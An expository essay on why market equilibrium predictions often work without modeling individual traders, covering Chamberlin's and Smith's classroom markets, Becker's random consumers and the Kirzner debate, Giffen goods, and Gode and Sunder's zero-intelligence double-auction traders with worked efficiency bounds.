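# Predicting market equilibria without modeling individual traders

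## What is predicted, and what is left out

A market price results from the decisions of many people, each with their own wants, private information and way of deciding what to do. Economists mostly forecast the price without modeling these people one by one. They take the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept, compute the price at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied, and predict that trade will take place near it. The calculation leaves out how a buyer decides what to bid, what she believes about the other traders, and how clever she is.

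Predicting equilibria without modeling individual traders works surprisingly often, even in laboratory markets where a couple of dozen students know nothing about each other's circumstances. It is less obvious why it works, because traders' willingness to pay or sell rules out some trades but leaves open a wide range of prices and quantities. Either the traders' reasoning narrows that range or some feature of their situation does.

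### A market with five buyers and five sellers

In a simple example, five buyers each want one unit of a good. Their values, the most each would pay, are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Five sellers each have one unit, and their costs, the least each would accept, are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Demand at a given price is the number of units the buyers want, supply is the number the sellers offer, and excess demand is demand minus supply.

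| Price | Units demanded | Units supplied | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5.50 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6.50 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

At any price between 5 and 6, buyers want three units and sellers offer three. A price and quantity at which these two amounts are equal is called a competitive equilibrium. The equilibrium price here is a range because, with only ten traders, supply and demand change in large steps.

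A trade at price p gives a buyer with value v a gain of v − p, and a seller with cost c a gain of p − c. At any price, these gains add up to v − c, the surplus of the trade. At equilibrium, the buyers with values 10, 8 and 6 trade with the sellers with costs 1, 3 and 5, for a total surplus of (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15. No other set of trades yields more. Adding a fourth trade, between the buyer at 4 and the seller at 7, would lower the total by 3. These two traders, along with the buyer at 2 and the seller at 9, are extra-marginal, meaning they would not trade at the equilibrium price. Allocative efficiency is the surplus a market realizes as a share of the largest surplus possible, so a surplus of 15 is 100% efficiency.

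Nothing so far pushes the ten people toward this outcome. Suppose the buyer at 10 meets the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 meets the seller at 7, and so on down to the buyer at 2 and the seller at 1, and each pair splits the difference. Everyone gains, but they trade five units instead of three, at prices from 1.50 to 9.50, for a total surplus of 5 and an efficiency of one third. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) noticed that the traders in one of his markets could all have paired off in much this way, and wrote that supply and demand schedules only "set broad limits on the behavior of the market".

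### Haggling in pairs and calling out to the room

Edward Chamberlin, an economist at Harvard, tried the experiment on his students and published the results in 1948. Each student held a card with a value or a cost, walked around the room and haggled with one person at a time, and Chamberlin wrote the price of each deal on the blackboard. He reported 46 such markets. Volume exceeded the competitive quantity in 42 of them and equalled it in the other four, while the average price was below the competitive price in 39, according to a 1995 account by Alvin Roth reproduced in the blog post *Chamberlin vs Smith in Roth 1995* (2016). *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* (Berczi, 1979) reports that Chamberlin thought he could explain the high volumes but not the low prices. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) quotes his broader suggestion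 that economists may unconsciously have attributed their own knowledge of the equilibrium to imaginary buyers and sellers, when real ones have no such knowledge.

Bergstrom (2004), in *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture*, turned a simple explanation for the high volumes into a theorem. If fewer than three units have been traded in the ten-person market, at least one of the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 and at least one of the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 have yet to trade. Any such pair can trade at a gain. If haggling continues until no profitable pair remains, at least three units must therefore be traded, and the total can easily be higher. Chamberlin enforced this condition himself. In four or five markets he found a profitable trade that nobody had made, and he counted it as made at the midpoint of the two cards. Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok later ran similar markets in 31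 classrooms and saw a few fall short of the equilibrium quantity.

Vernon Smith, who had taken part in Chamberlin's exercise as a graduate student, decided in 1955 that a fair test should use a form of trading more favorable to equilibrium, because failure to reach it would then be stronger evidence against the theory. He made two changes. First, he ran the market as a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Smith's students raised a hand and called their offers to the whole room, where anyone on the other side could accept. Second, he reopened the market several times with the same cards, so students came back having seen the previous period's prices. They still knew only their own card and what they had heard. Smith told buyers never to pay more than the number on their card and sellers never to take less, and no money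 changed hands.

The table gives six of the ten tests that Smith reported, with average prices in dollars.

| Test | Equilibrium price | Price in first period | Price in last period | Equilibrium units | Units in last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.425 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 15 | 16 |
| 6A | 10.75 | 5.29 | 10.90 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 3.40 | 2.12 | 3.34 | 9 | 9 |
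| 4A | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.32 | 10 | 9 |
| 8A | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.12 | 7 | 5 |

The most striking result came from Test 6A, where the average price doubled over four periods and ended within 15 cents of the predicted equilibrium price, which no student had enough information to compute.

Prices failed to settle at equilibrium in two of Smith's tests. In test 4A every seller had the same cost, 3.10 dollars, so sellers would have earned nothing at the equilibrium price. They held out for about 20 cents more, even after Smith cut demand. Smith later ran the same design with real payments, including five cents for completing a trade, and by the third period every trade was at 3.10. In test 8A only sellers could call out prices. Buyers who had overpaid in the first period then refused high offers, and the price stayed below equilibrium until Smith let buyers bid as well. Reaching equilibrium therefore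 depends on the trading rules and on whether marginal traders have an incentive to trade. However, Smith's experiments differed from Chamberlin's in both trading rules and repetition, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

Ten tests on one professor's students are a small sample. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) used a much larger one in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, drawn from some 2,000 classroom experiments in trading and bargaining that instructors ran between 2013 and 2017 on MobLab, a commercial teaching platform. The most common market had five buyers and five sellers with up to three units each, an equilibrium price between 110 and 114, and an equilibrium quantity of 13. Across 9,023 observations of trading, prices opened about 15% above equilibrium on average and settled 1.7% above it on the fitted path. Trading volume was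 slightly below the prediction.

Efficiency averaged 81.5%, roughly what the ten-person market would achieve if it traded one unit too many, for a surplus of 12 out of 15. Slightly less than half of the lost surplus came from trades by extra-marginal traders, and the rest from profitable trades that nobody made. Colin Camerer, one of the authors, compared the exercise to mixing the same chemicals many times, in Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times*. The comparison fits prices better than efficiency, because efficiency had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points and averaged only 69.5% among community college students.

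The most useful comparison is between the market and the ultimatum game, a bargaining game that students played on the same platform. One student proposes how to divide a sum, and another either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Lin and colleagues asked how much of the variation in average results reflected real differences between countries and regions. The share was about 87% for the proposers' offers, but 27% for the first price in a double auction and 18% for the last. Local habits of fairness seem to matter a great deal when two people divide a sum and rather little when ten people trade at once, as one would expect if the market setting strongly influences prices.

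Some caution is warranted because most of the students had no money at stake and the instructors may have favored designs known to converge. Prices converge more slowly when nearly all the surplus goes to one side, and the data include no markets of that kind. Five of the six authors also had financial or employment ties to MobLab, though they have made the data public.

### Four kinds of prediction

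Whether any of this counts as a successful forecast depends on what the forecaster set out to predict. The least demanding target is the direction in which the price moves. If every buyer's value in the ten-person market rises by 2, the equilibrium price moves from between 5 and 6 to between 6 and 7. A forecaster who knew only that buyers were willing to pay more, and none of the ten values, could still have predicted that the price would rise. Outside the laboratory, forecasters usually have only this kind of information. Forecasts of direction also have the best record, even in markets without a double auction. *A classroom market experiment*, a study of 243 markets in which first-year students in Britain haggled in pairs, compared sessions before and after a shift in supply or demand. The average price moved in the predicted direction in 65 of 73 comparisons.

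The price level is harder to predict, because the forecaster needs buyers' actual values and sellers' actual costs, and the market has to come close to the price they imply. In the same classrooms, the average price, rounded to the nearest pound, equalled the equilibrium of £20 or £30 only about 5% of the time. It came within £4 in about 70% of markets, but that is a loose standard when the two equilibria are £10 apart. Individual deals were more scattered. Only 15 to 20% were at the equilibrium price, and around 30% fit a cruder rule in which a buyer and seller who meet split the gain equally.

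A correct price does not guarantee efficiency. When the ten traders paired off badly and realized a third of the surplus, their average price was 5.50, the middle of the equilibrium band. A market can also be efficient at the wrong prices. If the right six people trade, they realize the full surplus of 15 whatever the prices, since each price only moves surplus between a buyer and a seller. Efficiency depends on who trades, and about 60% of the British classroom markets had too many trades.

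Who gains is the hardest thing to predict without modeling individual traders. Even at equilibrium, a price of 5 gives buyers 9 of the total gain of 15 and sellers 6, while a price of 6 reverses the shares. Away from equilibrium, skillful bargaining or a lucky meeting can move money from one person to another without changing the total. *Randomized Double Auctions* (Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts, 2020) reports on double auctions in which the supply of the good changed at random every period and anyone could buy and resell. Prices ended each period close to equilibrium, and efficiency started at 65 to 85% and rose with experience. But the traders with the most to gain in theory typically earned far less than predicted, and those with little or nothing to gain made modest profits from speculation.

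Economists have proposed several mechanisms that could support some of these forecasts without any account of how traders think. Budget constraints may be enough to determine whether demand rises or falls, because a buyer on a fixed budget can afford less of a good when its price rises, however carelessly she chooses. The rules of a double auction may produce efficiency by filtering out bad trades, even when the bids come from programs that pick numbers at random. An industry may look well run because firms that lose money close, whether or not the remaining ones tried to maximize profit. Asset prices may come to reflect the more accurate beliefs as investors who hold those beliefs grow richer at the expense of the rest. Arbitrage, which means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced to profit when the prices correct, may let a few informed traders set the price for everybody,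 provided they can keep their positions until the correction comes.

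## Budget constraints and downward-sloping demand

A household with 100 dollars can buy at most 20 kilos of coffee at 5 dollars a kilo, and at most 10 kilos at 10 dollars a kilo. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker argued that this tighter limit largely explains why people as a group buy less of a good when its price rises. The textbook explanation also assumes that every consumer consistently ranks all the combinations of goods she can afford and chooses the one she ranks highest. In Becker's model, consumers choose at random or out of habit, and market demand still slopes down.

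### Households that choose at random

Suppose a household has income m to divide between coffee, at price p, and everything else. The combinations that use up exactly m form its budget line. Becker's impulsive household picks a point on this line at random, with every point equally likely, which Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, compares to throwing a dart. Let α be the share of income that goes on coffee. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages one half. The household buys αm/p kilos, and over many households

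average demand = m/(2p).

With an income of 100 dollars, households buy on average 10 kilos of coffee at 5 dollars a kilo and 5 kilos at 10 dollars. Demand falls partly because the higher price makes households poorer. To remove this effect, economists study a compensated price change, in which income rises by just enough to keep the old bundle affordable. The old bundle averaged 10 kilos of coffee and 50 dollars for other things. At the new price it costs 10 × 10 + 50 = 150 dollars, and with an income of 150 dollars households buy 7.5 kilos on average.

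| Price of coffee | Income | Most a household can buy | Average purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 150 | 15 | 7.5 |

A consumer with consistent preferences would not buy more coffee after the compensated change either. If she chose 10 kilos at the old price, she could already afford every bundle on the new budget line with more than 10 kilos, and she chose none of them. The two theories therefore predict the same direction of change, but they can predict different sizes.

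The budget and the averages are of little use for predicting what any one household will buy. When the price doubles without compensation, a household that chooses at random still has a one in four chance of buying more coffee than before. Peck used random numbers in a spreadsheet to simulate a price cut from 2 to 1. Of the 14 households he lists, 4 bought less after the cut, but average purchases in his sample rose from 22.7 to 42.6 units, compared with 25 and 50 in the formula.

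The average demand of a larger group tends to be closer to the formula. The standard deviation of α is about 0.29, or 0.58 of its mean, so for the average of n households that choose independently, the typical random deviation is 0.58/√n of the mean. That is 5.8% for a hundred households and 0.58% for ten thousand. Small price changes therefore require large groups to detect. For a 1% price rise, it takes roughly 27,000 households for the fall in average demand to be twice the typical random difference between the averages before and after the rise.

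Households' independence matters as much as their number. If a rumor of a shortage leads everyone to buy coffee on the same day, the deviations all go in one direction, so a million households are no easier to predict than one.

Average demand also falls as the price rises when households do not have to spend their whole budget. If they pick at random among all affordable combinations, including those that leave money over, average demand is m/(3p), where m is the budget and p is the price. But the budget does have to stay fixed. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (Shalizi, 2018) illustrates the argument with a monthly grocery budget and a rise in the price of onions. If a family responds by taking money out of savings, m changes, and the arithmetic no longer determines how many onions it buys.

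Some household budgets do seem to bind as Becker's argument requires. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) cites a study of 2,100 households in the Philippines between 2003 and 2006. Among households with a smoker, those that bought a mobile phone cut their tobacco consumption per adult by about a third. The study's explanation is that they spent tobacco money on phone calls instead. However, the phones were not randomly assigned, and a household that buys its first phone may be changing in other ways too.

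### Habit, and firms that have to break even

Becker's inert household keeps buying its old bundle for as long as it can afford it. Suppose such households start out spread evenly along the old budget line, and the price of coffee doubles with compensation. Households that bought 10 kilos or less can keep their old bundle, because it costs no more than their compensated income of 150 dollars. Those that bought more have to change, and those that bought more than 15 kilos have to cut back on coffee even if they buy nothing else. If the households that have to change choose bundles at random along the new line, the average coffee purchase falls from 10 kilos to 6.25.

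The budget does not determine how much coffee the displaced households buy, however, so this has to be assumed. After a smaller price rise, from 5 to 6 dollars, compensated income is 110 dollars and a household can buy at most 18.3 kilos. If every displaced household spent its entire income on coffee, the average purchase would rise to 11.7 kilos. This would be strange behavior, but every household could afford it. Scarcity therefore makes a fall in demand likely for habitual buyers, but not certain.

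For firms, Becker used a different constraint, assuming only that a firm cannot run losses forever. Armen Alchian had similarly argued in 1950 that profits determine which firms survive. At a higher price, more techniques and scales of production at least break even. According to online reading notes on *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Becker let a competitive firm choose its output at random from the range that at least breaks even.

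Suppose a firm spends 16 + q² dollars to produce q units. At a price of 10, it covers its costs at any output from 2 to 8, so a random choice in that range averages 5. At a price of 17, the range is 1 to 16 and the average is 8.5. Below a price of 8, no output covers its costs, and the firm eventually closes. In this example, a firm that chooses at random produces, on average, exactly what a profit-maximizing firm would, but it earns less. At a price of 10, its profit averages 6 dollars, while a steady output of 5 would earn 9. Someone who saw only the industry's total output could not tell whether firms were choosing at random or maximizing profit.

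The exact match comes from the convenient cost function, but the upward slope holds more generally. Shalizi finds this half of the theory less tidy than the half about consumers. He also objects to Becker's insistence that firms have no budget constraint, which many small business owners would dispute. If firms had no budget constraint, Becker's reasoning about consumers would also be hard to apply to markets for machinery and other capital goods, where the buyers are firms.

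### Who changes the price?

Both halves of the argument start from a price and work out how households or firms respond to it. Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, objected in August 1962 that Becker had left out where the price comes from. According to *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013), Kirzner accepted that random and habitual buyers respond to changing prices as Becker described, but denied that they could move a wrong price toward the right one. He thought that correcting a price requires people who notice that their plans have failed and make better ones.

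Suppose 1,000 households with 100 dollars each choose at random when coffee costs 5 dollars a kilo, and sellers have 8,000 kilos. The households want about 10,000 kilos, so excess demand is 2,000. The market would clear at 6.25 dollars. But if households that find the shelf empty just choose again at random, and nobody else pushes the price up, coffee stays at 5 dollars and the shortage continues. Langlois summarizes Kirzner as arguing that Becker had not eliminated rationality. Someone on the supply side has to set prices, presumably firms that notice what is happening and respond sensibly.

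Becker published his reply in February 1963. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say it does not acknowledge the problem, and they suspect he tacitly assumed an auctioneer who calls out prices until the market clears. Kirzner published a rejoinder in the same issue, and the exchange ended without agreement.

Kirzner was right that m/(2p) gives the quantity at a price and not the price, but whoever changes the price need not be calculating. A shopkeeper who raises her price 1% whenever the shelf is empty and lowers it 1% whenever stock piles up would bring it close to 6.25 dollars without any idea of how to maximize profit. Kirzner might still have called her rational. In their introduction to the 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet summarize his position as being that Becker's individuals are rational because they pursue objectives. The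 shopkeeper is rational by that broad definition too, so the disagreement is partly about what "rational" means. The rest concerns a real gap, which can be filled only by specifying how prices change. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer do this with a double auction, citing Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder's 1993 finding that programs bidding at random in one can bring prices near equilibrium.

### When the share spent depends on the price

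Becker assumed that households were equally likely to choose any point on the budget line, but Peck showed that demand can slope downward without this assumption. If households with income m spend an average share s of it on coffee at price p, average demand is sm/p. This falls as the price rises whether s is a half or a twentieth, provided that s does not depend on prices or incomes. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, later claimed the result "irrespective of the underlying probability distribution" without repeating this condition. The proof depends on it, because demand rises if the price doubles and the average share more than doubles.

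A constant share also implies that a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 9% for every good. Peck illustrates an ordinary policy estimate with a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes that cuts purchases by 6%, so smokers spend more on cigarettes. In this example, random choice correctly predicts that purchases fall but overestimates how much.

For some very poor households it gets the direction wrong as well. Suppose a family needs 6,000 calories a day and has 12 yuan to spend. Rice costs 1 yuan per thousand calories and meat costs 4. The family likes meat, so it buys as much as it can while still getting enough to eat: 2,000 calories of meat and 4,000 of rice. If rice goes up to 1.50 yuan, the same diet costs 14 yuan. The family can then get its 6,000 calories for 12 yuan only by cutting meat to 1,200 calories and increasing rice to 4,800, so its demand for rice rises with the price.

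Economists call a good with this property a Giffen good. This family faces a budget constraint, as Becker's households do, and the most rice it could buy has fallen by a third. But the family was buying far less than that limit, so it could still buy more rice by raising the share of its income spent on rice from 33% to 60%, a proportionally larger increase than the rise in price. A forecaster needs to know what the family is trying to achieve to predict this.

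In *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption* (2008), Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller looked for families that buy less of a staple food when its price falls. In a field experiment in the Chinese province of Hunan, they gave randomly selected poor households vouchers that made rice cheaper for five months, and the households ate less rice. The effect appeared mainly among families who were poor but could still afford some other food. The arithmetic would suggest this, since a family that lives almost entirely on rice has no meat to give up when the price rises. A parallel experiment with wheat in Gansu province produced weaker evidence. The results show that a budget constraint alone cannot guarantee downward-sloping demand, even for the average of a large group. Because the study covered only very poor households, the whole market's demand for rice may still slope downward.

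Economists have therefore looked for extra conditions under which the slope must be downward. In *Law of Demand and Stochastic Choice*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2018) exclude Giffen goods by considering only normal goods, which people on average buy more of as they get richer. They prove that average demand for a normal good does not rise with its price if a consumer's random choices meet two requirements. She never picks a bundle when she could have had more of everything, and her odds of choosing one bundle over another do not depend on what else is available. Their framework includes a version of Becker's random consumer. It assumes more about how people think than it appears to, because they also show that such choices amount to picking at random among the bundles tied for first in a stable ranking.

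Werner Hildenbrand's 1983 paper *On the "Law of Demand"* puts the condition on the distribution of income instead. When the price of rice rises by a yuan, a household that buys q kilos becomes poorer by about q yuan. This loss changes its purchases by q times its response to losing one yuan of income. If the household buys less rice as it gets richer, the loss makes it buy more. But a household with no income buys no rice, so its purchases must rise with income before they can fall as it switches to meat.

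Hildenbrand showed that if households share the same consistent tastes and their incomes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the households that buy more of a good as their income rises at least offset those that buy less. If q is the quantity a household buys, the product of q and its rate of change with income is half the rate of change of q². The average of that product over all incomes therefore depends only on q² at the highest income, which cannot be negative. The same result holds for any distribution in which higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. Actual income distributions usually have a hump in the middle, so they do not satisfy this condition exactly. A narrow band of poor families, like those in Hunan, is far from satisfying it.

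Peck notes that Hildenbrand averages over many different households, whereas Becker in effect averages over many random choices by identical households. Jean-Michel Grandmont's 1992 condition also relies on differences between households, but it assumes much less about each one. Households must spend their budgets and react only to prices relative to income, but they don't need to have consistent preferences.

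Grandmont supposed that households' buying patterns are stretched versions of one another, so that one household responds to a coffee price of 5 dollars as another would to a price of 10. A 10% price rise then has the same effect on spending shares as replacing each household with one whose stretch factor is 10% larger. If the stretch factors are spread smoothly over a wide enough range, the new population is almost the same as the old one, so the average share spent on coffee hardly changes, as Peck's proof requires. The condition is hard to check because household surveys do not record stretch factors. But some such condition is still needed when there are several goods, because the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that rational individuals can produce almost any pattern of market demand.

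### Demand curves without preferences

Becker meant to defend standard economics against critics who found its assumptions about consumers unrealistic, by showing that markets would behave much the same even if those assumptions were false. Shalizi argues that in doing so Becker seriously damaged welfare economics, the study of whether people are better or worse off.

When the price of coffee doubles from 5 to 10 dollars a kilo, an economist can estimate the loss to consumers from the area to the left of the demand curve between the two prices. If demand is m/(2p), where m is income and p is the price, a household with an income of 100 dollars loses about 35 dollars. This interpretation holds if people buy coffee until another kilo is no longer worth its price to them. If they instead choose at random among the bundles that use up their budgets, average demand and the estimated loss are the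 same, but the estimate doesn't measure how much worse off anyone is. A household that dislikes coffee adds as much to it as one that loves coffee, because their choices don't reflect any ranking of bundles.

Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer similarly conclude that Becker's argument supports the claim that markets are orderly but not the claim that they are optimal. This problem does not arise in the laboratory markets of Chamberlin and Smith, because the experimenter wrote each buyer's value on a card and could add up the surplus directly. Outside the laboratory, economists have to infer values from choices.

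In the introduction to *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), Becker still made maximizing behavior central to his method, along with market equilibrium and stable preferences. He conceded in a footnote that demand would fall as price rises even without maximization. Shalizi finds it odd to keep an assumption because it makes no difference. He suggests it would be more sensible not to rely on it for anything until someone has independent evidence for it.

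Evidence that people choose consistently has to come from individual choices, since market demand slopes down whether or not they do. Experimenters give a person several budgets at different prices and check whether her choices contradict each other. Suppose she buys 5 kilos of coffee when the price is 5 dollars a kilo and her income is 100 dollars, and 12 kilos when the price is 10 and her income is 150. She spends the rest on other goods, whose prices stay the same. Each time she could have afforded the other bundle with money to spare, so no stable ranking in which more is better can explain both choices.

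Passing this test means little if almost anyone would pass. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by how often Becker's random consumer would fail it. With the two budgets just described, she fails only if she buys less than 10 kilos the first time (probability one half) and more than 10 the second time (probability one third), so she passes five times out of six. If her income had stayed at 100, the two budget lines would not have crossed and she could not have failed, so a useful test needs many budgets that cross.

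Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six experiments that used random choice as the alternative to rational choice. Economists often defend the rational model by saying that people behave as if they were maximizing, however they actually make decisions. Moscati and Tubaro think this defense is weak and has harmed the design of such experiments.

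*Are consumers rational?* starts from the hypothesis that consumers behave randomly, so that a consumer's mix of goods is unrelated to her prices and income. It counts her as a maximizer only if the data can rule this out. The test compares her actual record with rearranged versions of it. A household whose purchases never contradict each other can still fail if the rearranged purchases are just as consistent.

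## Random traders in a double auction

Becker's random households take the price as given. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had random traders set the price themselves by posting bids and asks in the kind of double auction that Smith ran with his students.

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) traces the idea to the stock market crash of 1987, which the press and most official reports blamed on program trading. He doubted this and started a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University, where students first traded by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with each other or with how the students traded by hand, but prices still settled in the equilibrium range of 82 to 86 dollars. When the students asked to compete against a program by their teachers, Gode and Sunder wrote one that picked prices at random, using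 a single line of code for its strategy. A market of twelve copies realized about 99% of the possible surplus, as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that could explain this, but fixing the many bugs they found did not change the result.

### Two programs and five markets

Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence (ZI) traders, because they have no memory, do not learn and pay no attention to other traders' offers. A buyer of the constrained type, ZI-C, runs through four steps:

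1. Take the most valuable unit not yet bought, and call its value v.
2. Draw a number between 0 and v, with every number equally likely.
3. Post the number as a bid.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a trade takes place, then return to step 1.

A ZI-C seller does the same with the cheapest unit it has not yet sold, drawing asks between that unit's cost c and 200, an upper limit that Gode and Sunder set above every buyer's value. The unconstrained type, ZI-U, draws every bid and ask between 0 and 200, whatever the value or cost, so it often trades at a loss. The two types differ only in the no-loss constraint.

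The main experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared both types with human traders in five markets that differed in their values and costs. Each market had six buyers and six sellers, except for one human market with an extra buyer. The human traders were graduate business students, according to a review by Ladley. They had four minutes per trading period, and the programs had 30 seconds.

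*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes the trading rules. A trade occurs when a new bid is at or above the lowest ask so far, or a new ask is at or below the highest bid so far, and the price is that of the earlier offer. Each trade cancels all remaining offers, and bidding starts again. Traders cannot resell units.

Efficiency averaged 78.3% with ZI-U traders, 98.7% with ZI-C traders and 97.6% with people. Adding the no-loss constraint to random bidding raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points, while replacing the constrained programs with business students lowered it by about one point. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

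The 20 points depend on the values and costs that the experimenters chose. In the ten-person market with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, ZI-U traders with enough time would trade all five units. The values add up to 30 and the costs to 25, so the surplus would be 5 out of a possible 15 no matter who traded with whom. Indiscriminate trading loses much less of the surplus in other designs. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, calculate that with the values and costs from one earlier experiment with human traders, trading every unit would still yield 88% of the possible surplus.

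The comparison with people also covers only total surplus, not how it was divided among traders. Prices in the ZI-C market that Sunder describes varied more than in the human one. Economists dispute whether ZI-C prices converge to equilibrium, and whether the no-loss constraint is a feature of the market or of the trader.

### Why random bids rarely produce bad trades

In the ten-person market, once the six traders who should trade have traded with each other, the no-loss constraint prevents any further trade, because the highest remaining value is 4 and the lowest remaining cost is 7. But the constraint does not ensure that only those six trade. It also permits the pairings that waste two thirds of the surplus, from a value of 10 with a cost of 9 down to a value of 2 with a cost of 1.

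Random bidding makes these pairings unlikely. Suppose asks can go up to 10, and a buyer and a seller each post one random offer. The chance that the bid reaches the ask is 45% for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 1. It is 5% for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9, and even lower for the other four bad pairs. A pair with little to gain can trade only at prices in the narrow range between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and two random offers rarely both fall within it.

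Competition between traders on the same side also helps. If the buyers at 10 and 2 each post one bid, the buyer at 10 bids higher nine times out of ten. More generally, a buyer with a low value w outbids a buyer with a higher value v with probability w/(2v). A buyer is therefore most likely to outbid a higher-value buyer when their values are close, and the resulting loss is small.

The 98.7% efficiency in the 1993 markets was also partly a result of how the experimenters distributed the units. Each trader held several units and had to trade them in order, buyers starting with their most valuable unit and sellers with their cheapest. Early in a period, the units on offer were therefore mostly ones that should trade at equilibrium. Extra-marginal units came up later, when fewer good trades remained for them to displace. Gode and Sunder acknowledged this in 2003 and reran some simulations with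 one unit per trader.

### Adding the rules one at a time

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, Gode and Sunder (1997) tried to measure how much each auction rule contributes to efficiency. Sunder's later summary gives the steps, and a small example is enough to reproduce the main numbers.

One seller has a single unit that costs him nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and n rivals each value it at b, which is between 0 and 1. The largest possible surplus is 1, but if a rival gets the unit, the surplus is b. As in the experiment, nobody can resell. With resale and enough time, the unit would end up with the buyer who values it at 1 under almost any rules.

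Suppose first that there is no price system, and the seller trades with a random buyer at a price they both accept. A rival gets the unit with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% if there are 99 rivals. Expected efficiency is then close to b, so it can be close to zero even though nobody makes a loss.

Each buyer now submits one bid. Offers must be binding, so that a rival who bids more than b and wins has to pay that bid. The no-loss constraint then keeps the rivals' bids at or below b. If buyers could back out after winning, a rival could bid 5 as easily as 0.1, and bids would give no information about values. The market also needs price priority, meaning that the highest bid wins.

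With these two rules, the result depends on whether the high-value buyer bids more than the best rival. Her bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When there are very many rivals, each bidding at random between 0 and b, the highest of their bids is almost exactly b. She beats it with probability 1 − b, for a surplus of 1, and otherwise a rival wins, for a surplus of b:

expected efficiency = (1 − b) × 1 + b × b = 1 − b + b².

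This is lowest at b = 1/2, where it equals 75%.

| Rivals' value b | Chance that a rival wins | Loss if a rival wins | Expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.25 | 81% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.10 | 91% |

The more a rival's trade would reduce efficiency, the less likely that rival is to win. This trade-off arises even though no trader weighs the profit from a bid against the chance of winning. Fewer rivals reduce efficiency less, because the best of a few random bids tends to be well below b. With a single rival, expected efficiency is always at least 87.5%.

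A double auction also lets the seller post an ask, which here is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A rival now wins a round only if the high-value buyer's bid and the seller's ask are both below b. The chance of that is b × b, compared with b when only buyers bid. However, the auction can now also fail because the best bid doesn't reach the ask. Even with no rivals, a random bid reaches a random ask only half the time, so an auction that ends after one round has an expected efficiency of 50%.

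Repeated rounds solve this problem. Suppose the best bid and the best ask stand until somebody improves on them. If the high-value buyer ever bids above b before a rival has traded, no rival can outbid her afterwards, and she eventually gets the unit. If her bid and the ask are both below b, a rival gets it. If her bid is below b and the ask is above it, which happens with probability b(1 − b), nothing is decided and everyone tries again. The chance p that a rival eventually wins therefore satisfies

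p = b² + b(1 − b)p, so p = b²/(1 − b + b²).

A rival wins with probability p, which reduces efficiency by 1 − b, so expected efficiency is 1 − (1 − b)p. It is lowest, at 81%, when b is about 0.64. This is the bound Sunder reports for the double auction. If unaccepted offers lapse after each round instead of standing, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 79%.

| Rules | Chance that a rival wins, with very many rivals | Lowest expected efficiency |
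|---|---|---|
| Random buyer gets the unit | nearly 1 | near 0 |
| Binding bids, highest wins | b | 75% |
| Bids and asks, repeated rounds | b²/(1 − b + b²) | 81% |

These are bounds on averages, so a single market can do worse. They also assume that everyone submits an offer before the market matches the best bid with the best ask. Sunder calls this a synchronized double auction and says he and Gode assumed it for convenience. The 1993 experiment used a continuous auction, in which a trade occurs as soon as two offers cross, so a rival can win by arriving early. In the extreme case where the first bidder gets the unit, price priority has no effect and a rival again wins with probability n/(n + 1). Continuous auctions are therefore less efficient in theory, though Sunder notes that they may find prices faster. Gode and Sunder measured 98.7% efficiency under less protective rules and with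 a much easier set of values and costs, so the 81% bound does not explain their result.

The bounds also depend on bids being spread evenly up to each buyer's value. Suppose the high-value buyer in the one-sided auction always bids a tenth of her value, while very many rivals with b = 0.2 bid at random. She always loses, and efficiency is 20%. Her bids satisfy the no-loss constraint and look more purposeful than random ones. Traders can therefore do worse than bid at random, and a market that works with ZI-C traders could work less well with people who bargain too hard.

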